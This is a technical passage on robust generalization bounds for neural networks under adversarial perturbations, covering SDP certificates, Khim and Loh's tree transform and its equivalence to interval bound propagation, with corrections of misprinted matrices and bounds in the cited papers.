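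The substitution sⱼ = (1 + s′ⱼ)/2 makes s′ⱼ run from −1 to 1, like the entries of t. Combining 1, t and s′ gives the vector y = (1, t, s′) of length D = 1 + d + h. Every term of the objective is now a coefficient times a product of two entries of y, and the matrix yyᵀ contains all such products. If a symmetric matrix Q(v, W) holds the coefficients, the objective is ¼⟨Q, yyᵀ⟩, where the angle brackets mean the sum of the products of matching entries.

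Every matrix yyᵀ of this kind is positive semidefinite, with diagonal entries of at most 1. The relaxation keeps these two properties and forgets that the matrix came from a single vector y:

f(x′) ≤ f(x) + (ε/4) · max over P ⪰ 0 with diag(P) ≤ 1 of ⟨Q(v, W), P⟩

The objective is linear in P and the permitted matrices form a convex set, so standard software can solve the problem in polynomial time. Because the objective pairs the entries of t with those of (1, s′), Grothendieck's inequality limits the overestimate from this step to a factor below 1.79. Unlimited error, as in the example of the two cancelling units, comes from letting the attacker choose s freely.

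A second hidden layer would add its own on/off variables. The gradient would then contain products of one variable from each layer, and multiplying by t would give products of three variables. The matrix yyᵀ contains only products of two, so this program cannot represent them. The argument does extend beyond ReLU to any activation function whose slope lies between 0 and 1, such as the sigmoid. The sigmoid's slope never exceeds 1/4, which makes the bound four times smaller.

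### A misplaced term in the matrix Q

Expanding the objective ½ Σⱼ (1 + s′ⱼ)vⱼ(wⱼ·t) shows what Q must contain. With W as the matrix whose rows are the wⱼ, its blocks are:

| | 1 | t | s′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0 | vᵀW | 0 |
| **t** | Wᵀv | 0 | Wᵀdiag(v) |
| **s′** | 0 | diag(v)W | 0 |

Raghunathan and colleagues print a different matrix, which Yin and colleagues copy. It has the linear term in the blocks that join 1 to s′ instead of those that join 1 to t. It therefore adds the constant to the wrong variable and encodes ½ Σⱼ s′ⱼvⱼ wⱼ·(𝟏 + t), where 𝟏 is the vector of ones.

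The printed matrix can make the program's upper bound on the damage too low. For a single unit with input weights (1, −1) and output weight 1, an attacker can raise ρ(x₁ − x₂) by 2ε when x₁ is greater than x₂, but the program with the printed matrix returns only ε. With the blocks in the right place, it returns exactly 2ε. In what follows, Q means the corrected matrix. The correction doesn't change the generalization bound of Yin and colleagues, because their proof uses only a limit on the sum of the absolute values of the entries, and that limit holds for both versions. It could affect the certified error rates that Raghunathan and colleagues report, if their code followed the printed formula.

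### How tight are the certificates?

The program depends on the weights but not on the image, so one solution per pair of classes works for every image. Ten digits require 45 programs, and each took about ten minutes to solve.

During training even this is too slow. Raghunathan and colleagues instead use the dual problem, in which any list of D numbers c gives a valid upper limit on the program's value:

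D · λ⁺(Q − diag(c)) + Σ max(c_l, 0)

where λ⁺ is the largest eigenvalue, or zero if all the eigenvalues are negative. Gradient descent can lower this quantity together with the ordinary training loss, so the network learns weights for which the certificate is good.

They tested the method on MNIST with 500 hidden units and ε = 0.1. For all five networks they trained, the SDP gave a tighter bound than simpler bounds based on the spectral or Frobenius norm of the weights. The network trained using the SDP bound misclassified 4.2% of clean test images and about 16% under PGD, and its certificate guaranteed an error of at most 35% under any attack. An adversarially trained network of the same shape had a lower PGD error, 11%, but its certificate was vacuous.

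A rival certificate by Zico Kolter and Eric Wong, based on linear programs, had the same weakness. For a network trained on it, it gave an error bound of 26%, while the SDP bound for the same network was 93%. For the SDP-trained network, the linear-program bound was 99%. Certificates of this kind are informative for networks trained to satisfy them but provide almost no information about other networks, even robust ones.

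### The surrogate loss

Yin and colleagues turn the certificate into a loss function for K classes. Let W₁ be the matrix of input weights, and let w₂,ₖ be the output weights for class k, which form row k of W₂. Define the penalty

Pen(W) = (ε/2) · max over k and z = ±1 · max over P ⪰ 0 with diag(P) ≤ 1 of ⟨zQ(w₂,ₖ, W₁), P⟩

The surrogate loss is the ramp loss of the clean margin minus Pen(W). Their Lemma 1 places it between two error counts:

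1[the attacker can make f err on x] ≤ φ_γ(margin(x, y) − Pen(W)) ≤ 1[margin(x, y) ≤ γ + Pen(W)]

where φ_γ is the ramp loss and 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

The original certificate has a separate penalty for each pair of classes, based on the difference between their output weights. Q is linear in those weights, so the penalty for a pair is at most the penalty for one class plus that for the other (with a minus sign), and hence at most twice the largest single penalty. That is why ε/4 has become ε/2. (With the printed matrix the lemma can fail. If two classes have the scores ½ρ(x₁ − x₂) and −½ρ(x₁ − x₂), an attack can cost the first class a margin of 2ε, and the printed penalty is ε.)

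This simplification further loosens an already loose certificate. Adding the same vector to the output weights of every class leaves the margins, decisions and pairwise penalties unchanged, because they depend on differences between those weights, but it can make Pen(W) arbitrarily large. The advantage is that Pen(W) is a single number for each network, independent of the input and label, so the surrogate margin is the clean margin minus a constant, as it was for a linear classifier.

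### The generalization bound

Theorem 8 of Yin and colleagues applies to networks f(x) = W₂ρ(W₁x) that satisfy four limits:

- the spectral norm of W₁ is at most s₁;
- the spectral norm of W₂ is at most s₂;
- the absolute values of all the entries of W₁ add up to at most b₁;
- the 2-norms of the rows of W₂, one row per class, add up to at most b₂.

The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. Let ‖X‖_F be the square root of the sum of all squared input values in the training set, which is at most B√n, and let d_max be the largest of d, h and K. For a fixed γ, with probability at least 1 − δ, every network in the class satisfies

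P(the attacker can make f err) ≤ (share of training examples with margin at most γ + Pen(W)) + (2/γ)·[ 4/n^(3/2) + C + 2εb₁b₂/√n ] + 3√(log(2/δ) / 2n)

where

C = (60 log(n) log(2d_max) / n) · ‖X‖_F · s₁s₂ · ((b₁/s₁)^(2/3) + (b₂/s₂)^(2/3))^(3/2)

(The printed theorem has 1/γ in place of 2/γ. As in the multi-class linear theorem, a factor of 2 from the uniform bound seems to have gone missing.)

The first term on the right replaces the robust training error. Unlike the exact error under attack, it can be computed, but it counts every training example whose clean margin does not exceed the penalty by γ. If an adversarially trained network has a vacuous certificate, this term alone can be close to 1.

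C is the complexity of the clean margins and does not depend on the attacker. It comes from *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, 2017), which covers the layers one at a time. An error in one layer reaches the output multiplied by the spectral norms of the layers after it, which gives the product s₁s₂. The logarithm of the number of functions needed to cover layer j to within ζⱼ is proportional to aⱼ²/ζⱼ², where aⱼ is proportional to bⱼ/sⱼ. If the errors may add up to ζ, the division of ζ among the layers that needs the fewest functions gives a logarithm proportional to (Σ aⱼ^(2/3))³/ζ². Dudley's integral uses the square root of this logarithm, which gives the exponents 2/3 and 3/2. The factor log(2d_max) comes from the covering numbers of the weight matrices, while the integral adds log(n) and the remainder 4/n^(3/2).

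The attacker's term, 2εb₁b₂/√n, comes from bounding the penalty Pen(W). The matrix P is positive semidefinite with diagonal entries of at most 1, so none of its entries exceeds 1 in absolute value. Therefore ⟨Q, P⟩ is at most the sum of the absolute values of the entries of Q. That sum is at most 4b₁b₂, so Pen(W) is at most 2εb₁b₂. Since the penalty is the same for every example, it is multiplied by the sum of the random signs, whose average absolute value is at most √n. Dividing by n gives the term.

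The bound depends explicitly on the dimension only through log(2d_max). But the dimension can still enter through b₁, which has to be large if the hidden units spread their weights over many pixels.

For MNIST the bound is vacuous for any weights. Suppose we scale all 60,000 images to the same length B, and the network has at most 784 hidden units. No margin can exceed √2·B times the product of the two spectral norms, so γ must be below that value or every training example counts as an error. For any such γ, the term (2/γ)·C is above 79. Bringing this minimum below 1 would take about 1.4 billion images. With ten classes, ε = 0.1 and images of length 1 or more, the attacker's term is less than a two-thousandth of C, so the bound for robust error is vacuous because the bound for ordinary error already is.

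### A lower bound at any depth

Yin and colleagues also prove a result about the adversarial loss itself, without the surrogate and for any number of layers. Let F̃ be the class of worst-case margins, under an ℓ∞ attack, of two-class ReLU networks in which the product of the spectral norms is at most r. Their Theorem 6 states that

Rad(F̃) ≥ cr( ‖X‖_F/n + ε√(d/n) )

for a constant c > 0 that does not depend on the problem.

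The proof uses the linear classifiers contained in the class. For any number a, ρ(a) − ρ(−a) = a, so two hidden units with input weights w and −w and output weights 1 and −1 compute the linear score w·x. If the network has more layers, the middle layers can pass the two values along, because a ReLU leaves nonnegative numbers unchanged. The first and last matrices have spectral norms √2‖w‖₂ and √2, and the others have spectral norm 1. The product is 2‖w‖₂, so the class includes every linear classifier whose weight vector has 2-norm at most r/2. A larger class never has a smaller complexity, so the lower bound for linear classifiers with p = 2 completes the proof. The √d comes from the linear case, where it arose from the distance to the corners of the cube. Tracking the constants gives c ≈ 0.09.

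For comparison, the bound of Bartlett and colleagues for networks without an attacker, as Yin and colleagues restate it, is

Rad(F) ≤ 4/n^(3/2) + (26 log(n) log(2d_max) / n) · ‖X‖_F · (Π sⱼ) · (Σ (bⱼ/sⱼ)^(2/3))^(3/2)

where sⱼ limits the spectral norm of layer j and bⱼ limits the sum of the 2-norms of its rows. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) counts bounds of this type among the most popular for deep networks. If we enlarge images from 784 to 3,136 pixels without changing their length, the logarithm raises this bound by about 19%, whereas ε√d doubles.

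The two results concern different classes, since the lower bound limits only the spectral norms. Limiting the row sums as well would not remove the √d unless the limits bⱼ were very strict, because the row sum is at most twice the spectral norm in every layer of the networks that compute linear scores. An entrywise limit on the first layer does exclude the cases that produce the √d. The sum b₁ would have to be 2√d to include the weight vector with d equal entries and 2-norm 1. Theorems 6 and 8 are therefore compatible.

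The contrast is between rates of growth, though, and has little bearing on images of realistic size. With two layers, 60,000 examples of length 1 and ε = 0.1, the lower bound for the attacked class exceeds the upper bound for the ordinary class only once each input has around ten trillion coordinates. A later section discusses whether √d also persists in subsequent upper bounds.

### Where the restrictions come from

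Theorem 8 has five restrictions, and only some of them are due to the SDP.

| Restriction | Origin |
|---|---|
| ℓ∞ attacks | Relaxation: the direction t ranges over a cube |
| One hidden layer | Relaxation: the objective may contain only products of two variables |
| Surrogate loss | Relaxation: the program gives only an upper limit on the damage |
| ReLU | Statement of the theorem: neither the relaxation nor the covering argument needs it |
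| Limit on the entrywise 1-norm of W₁ | Proof: it controls the size of the penalty |

Khim and Loh describe both papers as limited to ReLU networks with one hidden layer. That description is too narrow for Raghunathan and colleagues, whose certificate also covers sigmoids. The covering bound of Bartlett and colleagues allows any activation function that maps zero to zero and never increases the distance between two numbers, such as the hyperbolic tangent. The same proof of Theorem 8 would work for these functions, but Theorem 6 uses the ReLU to build the linear scores.

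We can also remove the 1-norm limit from the complexity term. The penalty is a constant for each network, so the grid of shifts that removed √d for linear classifiers works here unchanged. It replaces 2εb₁b₂/√n with the logarithm of the number of grid points, and again slightly raises the margin threshold. If the learner limits only the 2-norms of the rows of W₁, the entrywise sum may be √d times larger, but that factor is now inside the logarithm. A small 1-norm still helps because it keeps Pen(W) low, which reduces the number of training examples that count as errors.

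Deeper networks are harder to handle, but a cruder penalty could replace the SDP. An ℓ∞ perturbation has a 2-norm of at most ε√d, and each layer stretches it by at most the layer's spectral norm, so no margin can fall by more than √2·ε√d times the product of the spectral norms. This limit is also a constant for each network, and the rest of the proof by Yin and colleagues works at any depth. The drawback is a larger training-error term in the bound. The spectral limit was already looser than the SDP on all five of the networks with one hidden layer, and each further layer adds another worst-case factor to the product.

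A better semidefinite program (SDP) for deep networks appeared at almost the same time as the preprint of Yin and colleagues. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, gave an SDP that applies to arbitrary ReLU networks and yields meaningful certificates for three networks not trained against it. Zhang (2020), in *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, studied a slightly restricted version of the attack and proved that this certificate is exact for one hidden layer under mild assumptions but usually conservative for several. The 2018 SDP would not fit into Theorem 8 as it stands, because it ties each unit's output to the particular input under attack. Its penalty therefore varies from example to example, and the proof can no longer multiply one constant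 by the sum of the signs. The older certificate uses the same penalty for every input, which makes it loose but made the generalization proof easy.

### The experiment with a four-layer network

Yin and colleagues tested 1-norm regularization on a deeper network than their upper bound covers. They trained a ReLU network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers on the whole MNIST training set, adding λ times the sum of the absolute values of the weights to the PGD adversarial training loss. The difference between training and test error under PGD attack shrank as λ increased.

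Theorem 8 does not predict this result. It covers one hidden layer, and the network has three. The experiment also measures error under PGD, which is a lower estimate of the adversarial error, whereas the theorem concerns a surrogate that lies above it. The matrix form of a convolutional layer repeats each filter weight at every position in the image, so b₁ would be hundreds of times the sum that the penalty controls. Theorem 6 applies to fully connected networks of this depth, but it gives a lower bound on complexity, which cannot show that a penalty will help.

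As in the linear experiment, Yin and colleagues plot the gap against λ without showing the robust test error, and they try no other norm. Their finding is consistent with a special role for the 1-norm, but any penalty that keeps the weights small might have produced the same curve.

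## How did function transformations extend the bounds to deeper networks?

The semidefinite program behind Theorem 8 handles only one hidden layer because it can represent only products of two variables. Khim and Loh avoid this limit by replacing the classifier f with another function whose ordinary loss on a clean example is at least as large as the adversarial loss of f. Any upper bound on the new function's ordinary risk therefore also bounds the robust risk of f, so the attack needs no separate analysis.

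The supremum transform Ψf is one such function. It gave the exact worst case for linear classifiers, but for a network it is as hard to compute as the attack itself. Khim and Loh instead use a relaxation called the tree transform, Tf. It gives the attacker more freedom than a real attacker has, but it has an explicit formula at any depth.

### A separate perturbation for each path

Take a network with two hidden layers of two units each and a single output:

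f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ ρ₂( Σₖ bⱼₖ ρ₁(wₖ·x) )

where j and k run over 1 and 2, and the activation functions ρ₁ and ρ₂ never decrease. Suppose the label is −1, so the attacker wants f to be high. A real attacker has to choose one perturbation δ that suits both terms of the outer sum. If each term had its own perturbation, the total could only be higher, because the attacker could still choose the same one twice:

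max over δ of f(x + δ) ≤ Σⱼ max over δⱼ of aⱼ ρ₂( Σₖ bⱼₖ ρ₁(wₖ·(x + δⱼ)) )

Since ρ₂ never decreases, the attacker gets the highest value of term j by making the inner sum as large as possible if aⱼ is positive and as small as possible if aⱼ is negative. The maximum can therefore move inside ρ₂ without any loss. The inner sum also has two terms, and the same argument gives each of them its own perturbation δⱼₖ. What remains inside ρ₁ is a linear score, which an attacker limited to ε in the p-norm can move by exactly ε‖wₖ‖_q, with q the dual exponent of p. The result is

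Tf(x, −1) = Σⱼ aⱼ ρ₂( Σₖ bⱼₖ ρ₁( wₖ·x + sgn(aⱼbⱼₖ) ε‖wₖ‖_q ) )

If the label is +1, the attacker tries to lower f, and the shifts change sign. The network has four paths from its first hidden layer to the output, and each path has its own perturbation. The network looks like a tree when drawn with a separate copy of the input for each path, which explains the name.

A network with one input shows how much the two splits can strengthen the attack. Let both activations be ReLU, with w₁ = 1, w₂ = −1, all four bⱼₖ = 1, a₁ = 2 and a₂ = −1. Each unit in the second hidden layer computes |x|, so f(x) = 2|x| − |x| = |x|. Starting from x = 0, a real attacker can raise f by ε. After the first split, the attacker can set the first term's input to ε and leave the second's at 0, which raises the output by 2ε. After the second split, the attacker can use x = ε for the unit with weight 1 and x = −ε for the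 unit with weight −1. Both units are then active, and the output rises by 4ε.

For a network with L weight matrices the definition is the same. A path starts at a unit k of the first hidden layer and passes through one unit in each later layer. Its shift is −y·s·ε‖wₖ‖_q, where s is the sign of the product of the weights along the path after the first layer. Khim and Loh prove, by repeating the two steps above, that for any loss that never rises with the margin,

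adversarial loss of f = ordinary loss of Ψf ≤ ordinary loss of Tf

This inequality requires only that the activations never decrease. The complexity bound below also requires them to be 1-Lipschitz and to map zero to zero. ReLU, leaky ReLU and the hyperbolic tangent meet all three conditions. The sigmoid maps zero to 1/2, so it would have to be shifted first. GELU and Swish, two smooth alternatives to ReLU, decrease over part of the negative axis, so the maximum can't simply move inside them. The norm of the attack matters only in the last step, so any p-norm works. The networks are feed-forward and have no bias terms.

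### The generalization bound

Suppose that the class of networks and the data satisfy these limits:

- in each matrix Wⱼ with j ≥ 2, the absolute values in every row add up to at most Mⱼ;
- the Frobenius norm of W₁ (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is at most M_F;
- every row of W₁ has q-norm at most M_q;
- every input has 2-norm at most B.

The largest absolute row sum of a matrix is its ℓ∞-operator norm, the most by which the matrix can increase the largest coordinate of a vector. Write TF for the class of transformed networks. Khim and Loh's Lemma 2 states that

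Rad(TF) ≤ M₂⋯M_L · (M_F B + M_q ε) · (√(2(L−1) log 2) + 1) / √n

The paper uses d for the number of hidden layers, so a network of depth d has d + 1 matrices, and d equals L − 1 in the notation used here. The last factor grows slowly with depth. Its numerator is 2.2 for one hidden layer, 2.7 for two and 4.5 for nine.

Corollary 2 puts this into the uniform bound. For a monotone 1-Lipschitz loss with values in [0, 1], with probability at least 1 − δ, every network in the class satisfies

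R̃(f) ≤ (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(Tf(xᵢ, yᵢ), yᵢ) + 2M₂⋯M_L (M_F B + M_q ε)(√(2(L−1) log 2) + 1)/√n + 3√(log(2/δ) / 2n)

For the ramp loss with margin γ, the middle term gains a factor of 1/γ. The paper equates the robust risk of f with the ordinary risk of Tf, but its proposition shows only that the first is at most the second, and the network that computes |x| shows that the two can differ. The bound still holds because it needs only this inequality.

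A second version of the corollary, for the cross-entropy loss, separates the attacker's effect on the training term. It replaces the loss of Tf by the clean training loss of f plus

ε · (largest q-norm of a row of W₁) · ‖W₂‖_∞⋯‖W_L‖_∞ · (1/n) Σᵢ |g′ᵢ(Tf(xᵢ, yᵢ))|

Here ‖Wⱼ‖_∞ is the largest absolute row sum, and g′ᵢ is the slope of the loss at the transformed score. The slope is near zero on examples that even the transformed network classifies with a wide margin, so the penalty is small for a robust network. The paper states the bound for the full cross-entropy loss but proves it only for the loss capped at 1. Because the paper uses base-2 logarithms, the capped loss still equals 1 on every error, so the result bounds the error rate.

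### The peeling proof

Khim and Loh remove the layers one at a time, following a proof that Noah Golowich, Alexander Rakhlin and Ohad Shamir published for ordinary networks earlier in 2018. The last layer computes a weighted sum of its units' outputs, and the absolute values of the weights total at most M_L. For any fixed choice of the random signs, the sum's correlation with the signs is therefore at most M_L times the largest absolute correlation of any single unit. Removing the absolute value multiplies the bound by 2, because a sign vector and its negative are equally likely. The contraction inequality then removes the activation function, and the same argument applies to the layer below.

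Doing this directly would leave a factor of 2^(L−1). Instead, the proof bounds the average of exp(λ × correlation) and takes a logarithm at the end. The factors of 2 then add only (L−1)(log 2)/λ, and choosing λ to minimize the bound gives the square root in Lemma 2.

After L − 1 steps only a single path is left, and the quantity to bound is

wₖ·Σσᵢxᵢ − s ε‖wₖ‖_q Σσᵢyᵢ

up to the product of the row sums. This is the expression for a linear classifier with weights wₖ, apart from the sign s. Because s comes from the weights alone, it is the same for every training example, and the attacker's part is again one number times a sum of n random signs, whose typical size is √n. If the shift could change sign freely from one example to the next, that sum could be as large as n, and the attacker's term wouldn't shrink with more data. The number of paths never enters, since each step keeps only the worst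 unit.

The last line of the proof also shows that Lemma 2 is looser than necessary, because the proof needs only the largest 2-norm of a row of W₁ but replaces it with the Frobenius norm of W₁. For a first layer of 512 units whose weight vectors have equal 2-norms, the Frobenius norm is about 23 times as large.

With this correction, the attack adds only modestly to the complexity at any depth. Under an ℓ∞ attack, the 1-norm of a row is at most √d times its 2-norm, so the attack increases the ordinary bound by at most the fraction ε√d/B. With ε = 0.1 and a typical pixel brightness of 0.3, this fraction is a third. The same factor √d appears in the lower bound of Yin and colleagues, and limiting the 1-norms of the first-layer rows removes it in both cases.

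### Row sums against spectral norms

A drawback of peeling is that the bound multiplies row sums where Theorem 8 uses spectral norms. For a matrix with h columns, the largest row sum of absolute values can exceed the spectral norm by a factor of √h. For example, some orthogonal 256 × 256 matrices have all their entries equal to ±1/16. Such a matrix preserves the length of every vector, so its spectral norm is 1, but the absolute values in each row sum to 16. Three such layers after the first contribute a factor of 16³ = 4,096 to the bound in Lemma 2 and a factor of 1 to a product of spectral norms. The largest row sum can also be smaller than the spectral norm. A 256 × 256 matrix with ones in its first column and zeros elsewhere has row sums of 1 and a spectral norm of 16.

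Peeling also avoids the logarithms and large constants of the covering argument. For a network with one hidden layer and the 60,000 MNIST training images, the complexity term of Theorem 8 is above 79 for any weights, as the previous section showed. The complexity term in the ten-class version of Khim and Loh's bound, given below, is at least 0.36, and it reaches that value only if every image has the largest margin the norm limits could allow. If the margins are less than about a third of that maximum, this bound is also vacuous.

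### Where the tree transform is loose and where it is exact

Even when the complexity term is small, the training term can be large, because it measures the loss of Tf rather than the adversarial loss of f. The gap between the two can grow with the number of inputs. Consider the network with 2d hidden units

f(x) = Σᵢ [ρ(xᵢ) + ρ(−xᵢ)]

with ρ the ReLU, at the point x = 0 and with label −1. It computes the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates. Under an ℓ2 attack, the best perturbation spreads its length evenly over the coordinates and raises f by ε√d. In the tree transform, each of the 2d units receives the full perturbation and rises by ε, for a total of 2dε. With d = 784, that is 1,568ε in place of 28ε.

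The tree transform overestimates the increase by a factor of 2√d. The 2 comes from making xᵢ positive for one unit and negative for the other. The √d comes from letting every coordinate use the whole attack radius, when a real ℓ2 attacker has to divide it among them. An ℓ∞ attacker can move each coordinate by ε regardless of the others, so the true increase is dε and the tree transform is too high only by the factor of 2.

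Under an ℓ∞ attack, the transform can be exact, for example when all the weights of a two-class network are non-negative. To raise the output, the attacker adds ε to every coordinate. This raises the score wₖ·x of each first-layer unit by ε‖wₖ‖₁, the most any perturbation can achieve. Since the same perturbation is best for every path, allowing a different one for each path does not change the result, and Tf = Ψf.

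The argument also holds whenever, for each input coordinate, the weight products along all paths to the output have the same sign. The attacker then knows which way to move each coordinate, regardless of the others. But such a network is very restricted, because making a pixel brighter must always favour the same class. For an ℓ2 attack, even non-negative weights are not enough for the argument to hold. If f(x) = ρ(x₁) + ρ(x₂), the attack raises f by ε√2 from x = 0, whereas the tree transform gives 2ε.

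### Computing the transform with interval bound propagation

A network with three hidden layers of 512 units has about 134 million paths. Khim and Loh conclude that minimising the loss of Tf is feasible only for small networks. For larger ones, they suggest restricting the weights, for example by fixing their signs, or by replacing every ‖wₖ‖_q with a common upper limit so that there are fewer distinct perturbations. In their worked example, all matrices except the last must be non-negative.

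The shift of a path depends only on the unit where it starts and on the sign of the product of its later weights. The part of the tree below any unit appears once for every path from that unit to the output, but these copies differ only in the sign of the product of the weights above them. There are therefore at most two different copies, and it is enough to compute two values for each unit, a low one lₖ and a high one uₖ.

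In the first hidden layer, these values are

lₖ = ρ₁(wₖ·x − ε‖wₖ‖_q) and uₖ = ρ₁(wₖ·x + ε‖wₖ‖_q)

In every later layer, the high value of unit j is

uⱼ = ρ( Σ over positive bⱼₖ of bⱼₖuₖ + Σ over negative bⱼₖ of bⱼₖlₖ )

and the low value follows by exchanging the u's and l's inside the sums. At the output, where there is no activation, the high value is Tf(x, −1) and the low value is Tf(x, +1). For the three-layer network above, this takes 3,072 values in the hidden layers instead of 134 million paths.

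Under an ℓ∞ attack, the tree transform is the same function as a known algorithm, interval bound propagation (IBP). Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, enclose each unit's output in an interval and pass the intervals through the network layer by layer. A linear layer W turns intervals with midpoints μ and half-widths r into intervals with midpoints Wμ and half-widths |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of W's entries. With half-widths of ε at the input, the first layer gives the intervals wₖ·x ± ε‖wₖ‖₁, and an increasing activation maps the two ends of each interval. These ends are the l's and u's of the tree transform. Computing them through the whole network takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes.

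The two papers appeared in the same month, and the practical one effectively carried out the optimisation that the theoretical one described as requiring too much computation. Gowal and colleagues train on a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and the loss computed from the intervals. They start with ε = 0 and raise it slowly, because training at the full radius immediately is unstable. Their best networks had a verified test error of 2.23% on MNIST at ε = 0.1 and 67.96% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. These figures come from an exact solver, so the interval bounds on the same networks may be weaker. Any image the solver could not settle in time was counted as an error.

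The equivalence also makes later work on intervals relevant to Khim and Loh's training term. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) studies networks without activation functions, where the output range can be computed exactly. The true half-width of the output is |W_L⋯W₁| times the vector of input half-widths, while interval propagation gives |W_L|⋯|W₁| times the same vector. The interval half-width can be larger because taking absolute values before multiplying the matrices prevents positive and negative terms from cancelling.

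The orthogonal matrix with entries ±1/16 can be chosen symmetric, so that applying it twice returns the original vector. A network with two such layers, identity activations and the first coordinate as its output therefore computes f(x) = x₁. Khim and Loh's theorem covers this network, since the identity function satisfies all the conditions on activations. An ℓ∞ attack changes the output by at most ε, but the intervals grow by a factor of 16 in each layer, and the tree transform gives a bound of 256ε. *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (2024) proves that for orthogonal layers the intervals grow exponentially with depth relative to the true range.

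Mao and colleagues also prove that a two-layer linear network has exact intervals if and only if, for each input and output, the nonzero weight products along the paths between them all have the same sign. The tree transform was exact under the same condition above. They measure tightness as the true width divided by the interval width. In linear networks with random initial weights, tightness falls polynomially with network width and exponentially with depth. Training on the interval loss raises tightness almost to 1 but lowers ordinary accuracy, and experiments with ReLU networks are consistent with these results. Training on PGD examples barely raises tightness. For a deep network trained adversarially in the usual way, the first term of Corollary 2 is therefore likely to be far above the true robust training error.

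### Several classes and regression

With K classes, Khim and Loh transform each class's score separately, as they did for linear classifiers. For the ramp loss with margin γ, Corollary 4 has the complexity term

(8K/γ) · M₂⋯M_L (M_F B + M_q ε)(√(2(L−1) log 2) + 1)/√n

and its training term is the average ramp loss of the transformed margins. M_L now limits the row sum of every class's output weights. As in the linear case, the bound grows linearly with K, and the paper prints an equality where only "at most" holds.

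Gowal and colleagues build the same vector of worst-case scores, but they also give a tighter alternative. They subtract the correct class's output weights from a rival's and pass the intervals through the combined weights, instead of computing a separate interval for each class's score. A hidden unit that contributes equally to both scores then cancels out. In the separate transforms, that unit takes its low value in the correct class's score and its high value in the rival's, which reduces the margin even though no attack on that unit could. For the same reason, non-negative weights no longer guarantee that the bounds are exact when there are several classes.

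For regression, Khim and Loh again use both the highest and the lowest prediction, here T₊f(x) = Tf(x, −1) and T₋f(x) = Tf(x, +1). The loss is |f(x) − y|^r, capped at c^r, and the surrogate takes whichever of the two transformed predictions gives the larger loss in its own direction. The complexity term is

4r c^(r−1) · M₂⋯M_L (M_F B + M_q ε)(√(2(L−1) log 2) + 1)/√n

and the final term of the uniform bound is multiplied by c^r. The factor r c^(r−1) is the steepest slope of the capped loss, and the second transform again doubles the complexity. The paper claims the result for every r > 0, but for r below 1 the loss is infinitely steep at zero and the Lipschitz argument fails.

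Corollary 8, the regression bound for networks, also has a misprint in its training term, which contains f where the proof has T₊f and T₋f. As printed, the bound is false. If y always equals x, the network ρ(x) − ρ(−x) = x has no training error, but an attacker can still cause a squared error of ε² on every example. The complexity term vanishes as n grows, so for large n the printed bound is smaller than that error.

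### Comparison with the semidefinite surrogate

Yin and colleagues describe the two surrogate losses as "not directly comparable". Khim and Loh argue in an appendix that, for networks with one hidden layer, neither loss is always smaller. Yin and colleagues also describe Khim and Loh's work as limited to two classes, which doesn't match its January 2019 revision.

The example network has three inputs, two hidden units with weights (1, 2, 3) and (10, 20, 30), and three classes with output weights (1, 1), (−a, −a) and (−b, −b), where 0 < a < b. At the input (c, c, c), with c > ε and class 1 correct, the clean margin is 66(1 + a)c, and class 2 is the highest-scoring incorrect class. The tree transform lowers the margin by 66(1 + a)ε, exactly as much as a real attack does. The penalty in the semidefinite surrogate is 132bε if b is at least 1. This penalty comes from class 3, which is never the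 highest-scoring incorrect class, so increasing b can make the semidefinite loss arbitrarily bad while the tree transform stays exact.

For the opposite case, the paper sets a = 0.5 and b = 0.6 and compares a penalty of 79.2ε for the semidefinite surrogate with 99ε for the tree transform. But the first figure comes from the formula 132bε, which holds only for b ≥ 1. For smaller b, the largest penalty comes from class 1 and equals 132ε, so the semidefinite surrogate is worse here too.

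The claim is nevertheless true, as a different example shows. Let g(x) = ρ(x₁ + x₂) + ρ(x₁ − x₂), give the two classes the scores g and −g, and take the point (X, 0) with X > 2ε and class 1 correct. Both units stay active throughout the ball, so g = 2x₁ there. The three quantities are then as follows:

| | Reduction of the margin |
|---|---|
| Real ℓ∞ attack | 4ε |
| Semidefinite penalty | 2(1 + √2)ε ≈ 4.83ε |
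| Tree transform | 8ε |

The tree transform lets x₂ be negative for the first unit and positive for the second. The semidefinite program uses the same attack direction for both units, and its relaxation is only slightly loose.

Unlike the semidefinite program, the tree transform takes the input into account. For the two cancelling units of the previous section, with shared input weights w, the semidefinite program bounds the change by ε‖w‖₁ for every input. The tree transform gives a worse bound of 2ε‖w‖₁ if both units are active throughout the ball. But if w·x is below −ε‖w‖₁, it correctly gives zero, because both units are then off for every perturbation.

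The two theorems differ in reach as follows:

| | Yin and colleagues, Theorem 8 | Khim and Loh, Corollaries 2 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers | One | Any number |
| Activation | ReLU | Non-decreasing, 1-Lipschitz, zero at zero |
| Attack | ℓ∞ | Any p-norm |
| Effect of the attack on the margin | The same penalty for every input | Depends on the input |
| Limits on later layers | Spectral norm and row 2-norms | Absolute row sums |

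Khim and Loh thus removed the restrictions on depth and attack norm and allowed a wider choice of activation functions. Both theorems still bound the robust risk through a surrogate loss that lies above the adversarial loss, and neither gives an upper bound on the complexity of a network's adversarial losses. The grid of fixed shifts that removed √d from the attacker's term for linear classifiers also doesn't carry over directly, because in the tree transform the shifts pass through the activation functions, so their effect on the output varies with the input.

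## What does a bound on a surrogate loss prove?

A surrogate loss that is never smaller than the adversarial loss gives an upper bound on robust risk. Yin and colleagues rely on this fact, as do Khim and Loh. However, in a table comparing earlier work, Xiao and colleagues list a limitation of such methods, which is that they "cannot bound the robust generalization gap". The objection is partly right, because a bound on risk and a bound on the gap are different guarantees.

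### Robust risk and the robust gap

Let R̂(f) be the expected surrogate loss on a new example, R̂ₙ(f) its average on the training set, and Ĥ the class of surrogate losses. If the surrogate is never below the adversarial loss and has values in [0, C], then with probability at least 1 − δ, every f in the class satisfies

R̃(f) ≤ R̂(f) ≤ R̂ₙ(f) + 2 Rad(Ĥ) + 3C √(log(2/δ) / 2n)

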